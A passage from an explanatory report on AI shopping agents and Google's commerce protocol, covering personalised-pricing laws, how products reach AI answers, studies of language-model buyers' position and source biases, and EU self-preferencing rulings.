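If a shop in New York State uses an algorithm and a person's data to set a price, it must show this sentence near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The state began enforcing the law on 10 November 2025, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation for companies that ignore a warning, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

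The National Retail Federation, which hosted Google's UCP launch, sued to block the law as compelled speech. A federal court dismissed the case in October 2025, reasoning that the sentence the law requires must be accurate because the law applies only when the sentence is true (passage published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The federation appealed, and in February the Electronic Privacy Information Center filed a brief defending the law, arguing that the First Amendment does not bar it (summarised in EPIC, 2026).

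Several places have since gone further and banned the practice, or are trying to:

| Place | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Ban | Law |
| New Jersey | Ban | Signed in July 2026 |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Approved by the council on 12 November 2026 |
| New York State | Ban | Passed in June 2026, still unsigned in mid-November |
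| California | Ban | Passed by the Assembly in May 2026, still a bill in late August |

The reports differ on some details. MediaPost's headline, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026), limits the ban to groceries, while PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) mentions no such limit. Smalley counts Connecticut among the states with bans. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* describes a label that Connecticut will require from July 2027, which tells shoppers that a price "was increased" using their data. Connecticut's law may contain both a ban and the label requirement.

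The FTC has said that it lacks the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. In August it proposed a policy under which companies would have to disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis and with what types of data. A label with only New York's sentence would meet only the first requirement. The policy would not be a binding rule, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law. The FTC took comments on the proposal until 21 November.

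On 28 October the FTC also ordered nine companies, including Walmart and Target, to explain how they set prices. They have 45 days to answer, so the first evidence from retailers' own records may reach the agency in mid-December. The orders are part of a market study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

### Would these laws catch the $99 suitcase?

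Most of these rules address shops that secretly charge some people more. The shop in the earlier example raises its price for everyone and then secretly gives some people a discount, which is harder to catch.

New York City exempts "bona fide discounts" that are legitimate and transparent. The shop would argue that its 10% discount qualifies. The city could answer that nobody outside the chosen group can see how to get it, and that the shop raised the price so that it could offer the discount. Shoppers would probably not see Connecticut's label, since the shop did not use personal data to increase the price to $110.

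Lawyers disagree about whether the FTC's draft covers coupons. InfoLawGroup reads it as leaving coupons and loyalty discounts alone, while Crowell & Moring advises companies in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) that it covers individual discounts and coupons too. The draft is clearer about false discounts: a shop that describes a price as specially selected for someone may be deceiving them if the price is no bargain. This shopper pays $99 and thinks they have saved $11, but they have saved only $1 because the price was $100 before the change.

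New York's existing label fits best, because it applies to prices whether they went up or down. If an algorithm used the shopper's data to produce the $99 price, the shopper should probably see the label. The people who pay $110 would not see it, although they are the ones who lose. The shop would also have to get the label onto Google's screen. It could use UCP's mandatory disclosures to show the label at checkout, but the shopper may have seen the price earlier in the conversation.

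### Why agents could push prices down

Agents could also make it harder for shops to charge more than their competitors. A person who wants a suitcase may check only two or three shops, so a shop that charges $110 may still make the sale because the shopper never finds the one that charges $100. An agent can compare prices at 20 shops, including delivery, in seconds. If enough shoppers use such agents, the more expensive shop has to cut its price or lose them. Universal Cart already does part of this by watching prices and finding discount codes.

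Price comparison lowered prices when it first moved online. Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, studied American life insurance in the 1990s, when new websites let people compare quotes. Prices fell by 8% to 15% as internet use spread. They fell most for the groups that had gone online fastest, and did not fall for kinds of insurance that the sites left out, so the comparison sites were probably the cause.

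An agent could also protect its user against personalised prices. The FTC notes that people who know about the practice can use private browsing or choose another shop. An agent could take similar precautions routinely, for example by asking for a price without giving any details about the shopper, asking again with their loyalty membership, and taking the lower price. UCP allows this because a platform does not have to send context. Whether an agent does this depends on the company that built it, and a company that earns money from retailers' adverts has less reason to build an agent that does.

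Shops also adapt when shoppers can easily compare prices. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studied shops that sold computer memory through a price comparison site. When a shop raised the price of its cheapest module by 1%, its sales of that module fell by more than 20%. The shops responded by advertising a poor module at almost no profit and then steering visitors towards better ones with higher margins. Shopping agents may likewise lower the prices of goods that are easy to compare and give retailers a stronger reason to upsell.

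## Which products an assistant shows

Whether someone buys a particular suitcase through AI Mode depends on whether it can appear in an answer, how high Google places it, and whether the shopper can buy it on the spot. UCP deals mainly with the purchase:

| Question | What decides it on Google | UCP's part |
|---|---|---|
| Can the suitcase appear? | The retailer's product data and Google's approval | None in AI Mode, though agents without product data can use UCP to search a shop's catalogue |
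| How high does it appear? | Google's ranking | Google has not disclosed any |
| Can the shopper buy it there? | The retailer's integration and Google's selection | UCP carries the order |

### From the product feed to an answer

A product feed is a file in which a retailer lists its products with their prices, sizes, pictures and other details. A suitcase gets from the feed into AI Mode roughly as follows:

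1. The retailer uploads the feed to Merchant Center.
2. Google checks the data. According to Google's *Product data specification*, a missing size, a poor picture or details that conflict with the retailer's website can keep a product out of adverts and free listings.
3. Google adds the approved listing to its Shopping Graph.
4. A shopper asks for a light suitcase, and Google's AI selects products that fit.
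5. If the retailer takes part in the checkout and has marked the suitcase with the `native_commerce` attribute, Google adds a "Buy" button.

UCP matters only at the last step, when the shopper buys. Retailers can appear in AI Mode without it, and even a perfect UCP integration won't produce sales there if errors in a retailer's feed keep its products out.

The new data fields that Srinivasan announced in January affect the fourth step. She promised "dozens", but Productsup's *Google introduces 6 conversational attributes in Merchant Center* counts six that Google has documented. They cover answers to common questions, links to documents such as manuals, related products, groups of variants, how those variants differ, and a product's popularity at the shop.

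In an example from Google's *Question and answer [question_and_answer]*, a retailer answers "Does it support Bluetooth?" and states that the product has no headphone jack. A luggage shop could likewise state that a suitcase is too big to fit under an aircraft seat. It could also use the related-products field to list a matching bag as an accessory and a similar suitcase as a substitute. An assistant might suggest the substitute if the first suitcase sells out.

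The fields are optional and don't affect whether Google approves a product, according to Mergado's *AI Mode attributes in Google Shopping feed (conversational attributes)*. Dataiads, which sells feed software, notes that Google has not documented a ranking boost for them. They may still help a product appear, because an assistant can't match a suitcase to a question about aircraft seats if the data doesn't include its size. Retailers outside the United States can use the fields, although they can't yet join the checkout.

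### Will retailers without UCP lose visibility?

Consultants in search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of getting web pages to rank higher, have made two claims about which products an assistant shows. Search Engine Land's *How Google’s Universal Commerce Protocol changes ecommerce SEO* argues that product feeds and Merchant Center data now determine how visible products are in Google's AI shopping. That is plausible, but a retailer can supply good data without adopting UCP. Aleyda Solis' *What UCP Means for Ecommerce SEO* goes further and warns that if an agent cannot reliably use a merchant's checkout, the merchant "can be excluded, regardless of page rankings".

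Solis is right about some requests. If a shopper tells an agent to buy a suitcase by tonight, a shop that the agent can't order from is no use. But if the shopper only asks which suitcases are good, an assistant can recommend one and link to the shop.

Google's public comments leave open whether UCP affects ranking. When a consultant predicted in January that UCP would ruin the SEO trade, Google's John Mueller disagreed. He advised consultants to help clients set up UCP but added that "it won't be the only way customers buy", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's John Mueller Says Universal Commerce Protocol Won't Kill SEO* (2026). His answer was about how people will buy, not about ranking. Rijo noted in October that Google had also not disclosed how Universal Cart ranks products.

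Two facts support the consultants' worry. Google warns retailers that removing the UCP add-on ends their ability to "show" products in agentic shopping, and OpenAI said it considered Instant Checkout when ranking merchants that sold the same product. However, Google let only selected merchants use its checkout for most of 2026. If it had hidden everyone else's products, AI Mode would have had few to recommend. Products with a buy button could still get a smaller advantage, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of it.

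### Two identical suitcases, one with a buy button

Suppose two shops sell the same suitcase for $100 with the same delivery terms, and only one has a buy button in AI Mode. If that shop sells more, Google may be showing its suitcase more often, which is a ranking advantage. Or shoppers may see both equally often and choose the one that takes fewer clicks to buy, which is a convenience advantage.

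Sales alone can't distinguish the two. In this invented example, a shop adds the button and its monthly sales rise from 20 to 30:

| | Times AI Mode shows the suitcase | Sales | Sales per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the button | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| After, if the advantage is convenience | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| After, if the advantage is ranking | 1,500 | 30 | 20 |

The shop would also need to know where in the answer the suitcase appeared, because a higher position can raise sales per showing. The button may not be more convenient, since Walmart's shoppers completed fewer purchases inside ChatGPT than on Walmart's website.

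Convenience could also raise a product's ranking. If Google's system ranks products higher when they sell well, the extra sales from the button would move the suitcase up even if the button itself were not a ranking factor.

Google has begun to give merchants more data about AI shopping. In September it introduced a dashboard called AI Performance Insights, according to MediaPost's *Google Agentic Updates Support Shorter AI Commerce Timelines* (2026), and Southern reported wider AI insights in Merchant Center the same day. Such reports would help with the suitcases only if they counted how often AI Mode showed each product, and where, separately from sales. Google could answer the question more directly by randomly assigning shoppers to see the same listing with or without the button.

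### What makes an AI agent pick one product over another

Researchers can vary the list of products they give an AI model, though they cannot vary Google's ranking. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models to choose a good product for a typical person. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page, assigning positions and tags at random and randomly altering prices, ratings and review counts.

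From the choices they estimated a weight for each feature. A weight of *w* multiplies a product's odds by *e* to the power *w*. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the tag "Overall Pick" a weight of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The tag raises them to 2.9 to 9, or 24%. The table applies the same calculation to other changes:

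| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Price rises by 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |

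The models therefore discounted adverts slightly, but advertising can still work with them because an advertiser usually pays for a better position as well as the tag. By the same weights, an advert that moved the product from the bottom row to the top would raise its share to 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini.

Product order still affected the models' choices when the models received a plain ranked list of product data with no page layout, which is closer to what an agent gets through a protocol such as UCP. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Two identical suitcases at the same price could therefore sell very differently because one was listed first.

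Sellers can also influence the choice through their descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. So retailers have a reason to write their product data for AI models as well as for people.

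### Do newer models choose differently?

Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price in about 9% of trials. But an update can change a preference without improving it. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row, and the official release favoured those in the top row.

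Position may matter less to some later models. In the shopping tests of *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), a position test barely affected Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy went from 92% to 94%. Adding a popularity claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points across all the models tested. However, these tasks had a correct answer, while models in the mock shop often had several good products to choose from, so position could matter more there.

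The shop's name also affects the choice. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each result through every position in the list. All 12 models selected Walmart's products more often than those of an average source, by 11 to 25 percentage points. Only two favoured Target, although it is also a large general retailer.

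The models sometimes chose a worse product because of where it came from. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases in which a model selected only one of them:

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | How often the model chose the worse one (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Disfavoured | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
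| Disfavoured | Favoured | 2% |

Models selected a result more often when the researchers gave it the name of a favoured source and kept its text the same. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones. Models relied less on the source when the researchers supplied missing information about the product, which suggests that a little-known luggage shop could partly offset its disadvantage by filling in its product data.

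These results show that a model can add its own preferences to whatever list it receives. They don't show how AI Mode ranks suitcases, because Google's own systems select and order the products its assistant receives. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had 17 models choose between two product pages and matched the products' ratings and prices in some trials. Adding a buy button to one of two matched pages would show whether an agent prefers the page with the button.

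### What happens to visits to retailers' sites

Native checkout replaces some visits to retailers' sites, and retailers can also lose visits from shoppers who buy nothing, because those shoppers may learn enough from an AI answer to rule a product out. Search Engine Roundtable said that AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's ordinary results, lead to less traffic for websites. That complaint is common, but it is not a measurement of retailers' losses, and Google does not appear to have published one. Shopify's figures show that visits to its merchants' stores from traditional search have grown over two years.

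Changes to Google's pages can reduce visits to businesses' websites. After Google redesigned its European results to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), hotels there lost 30% of their clicks and 36% of their direct bookings compared with hotels in other markets, according to figures from the hotel technology company Mirai reported by PPC Land (2026). These figures cover hotels and an older kind of results page, so they can't be used to estimate how AI Mode affects shops.

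### Whether Google may favour its own services

Google ranks products and also runs shopping services, so it could use the ranking to favour those services over rivals, which is called self-preferencing. The European Commission opened a case about it in 2010 and in 2017 fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service. In 2022 the EU wrote a ban on self-preferencing into the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and Google later lost its final appeal against the 2017 decision. Tech Policy Press recounts this history.

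Litigation over the old case continues in other courts. Quartz (2026) reported that a Swedish court ordered Google to pay about €1.7 billion in damages to Klarna's price comparison business. Google has told a tribunal that it ended the conduct after the 2017 decision, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*.

Google's €460 million fine of July 2026 was for breaking the DMA's ban. European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) covers price comparison along with services such as flights, hotels and maps. PPC Land sets out the Commission's test, which has three parts:

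1. Google offers a service that is separate from its search engine and appears in the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear there.
3. Google gives its own service more prominence, for example through a better position, pictures or filters.

Google argued that its product boxes were search results in another format. The Commission answered that a box becomes a separate service when people can use it to compare offers and start a purchase. It reached the same conclusion about boxes that draw their contents from a pool chosen in advance instead of from the whole web.

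The decision does not cover AI Mode, but this reasoning could apply to it. In countries where Google offers its checkout, people can compare suitcases in AI Mode and start buying one. Many of the listings come from data that retailers have sent to Google. The Commission also objects when Google, without good reason, makes rival services become its partners to get equal prominence. A price comparison site that had to join a Google programme to appear in AI Mode could use that argument.

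A luggage shop that ranks lower because it has no buy button would have a harder case, since the ban protects services that compete with Google's and the shop doesn't offer one. It might rely instead on the DMA's requirement that ranking conditions be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The question is hypothetical for now because Google doesn't offer the checkout in the EU.

Google replied that the DMA makes its products worse. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in July that Google would have to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer, had answered a similar argument in 2025 by pointing out that the law does not require Google to remove anything. His reading fits the order better, because the Commission lets Google either give rivals the same prominence or take it away from its own services. Google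 would therefore be choosing to remove a feature, though that may be the cheaper option.

On 8 September, two weeks before the deadline to comply, Google changed its European search results. Foo reported in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that one specialised search service now appears at the top, followed by two others with fewer details. Hotels, airlines and restaurants come below them, without live prices. Google's algorithm still decides the ranking. Google called the change the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history.

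The Commission had already described Google's proposals for its free shopping, hotel and flight results as "substantial progress", but was still assessing the changes to shopping adverts. It was also discussing with Google how the decision's principles should apply to AI Mode, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026).

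Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against the decision but does not appear to have announced one. It has gone to court over two other DMA orders (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). One would require Google to share search data with competitors. The other would require it to open Android phones further to rival AI assistants, so that a shopper could, for example, call up ChatGPT by voice instead of Gemini.
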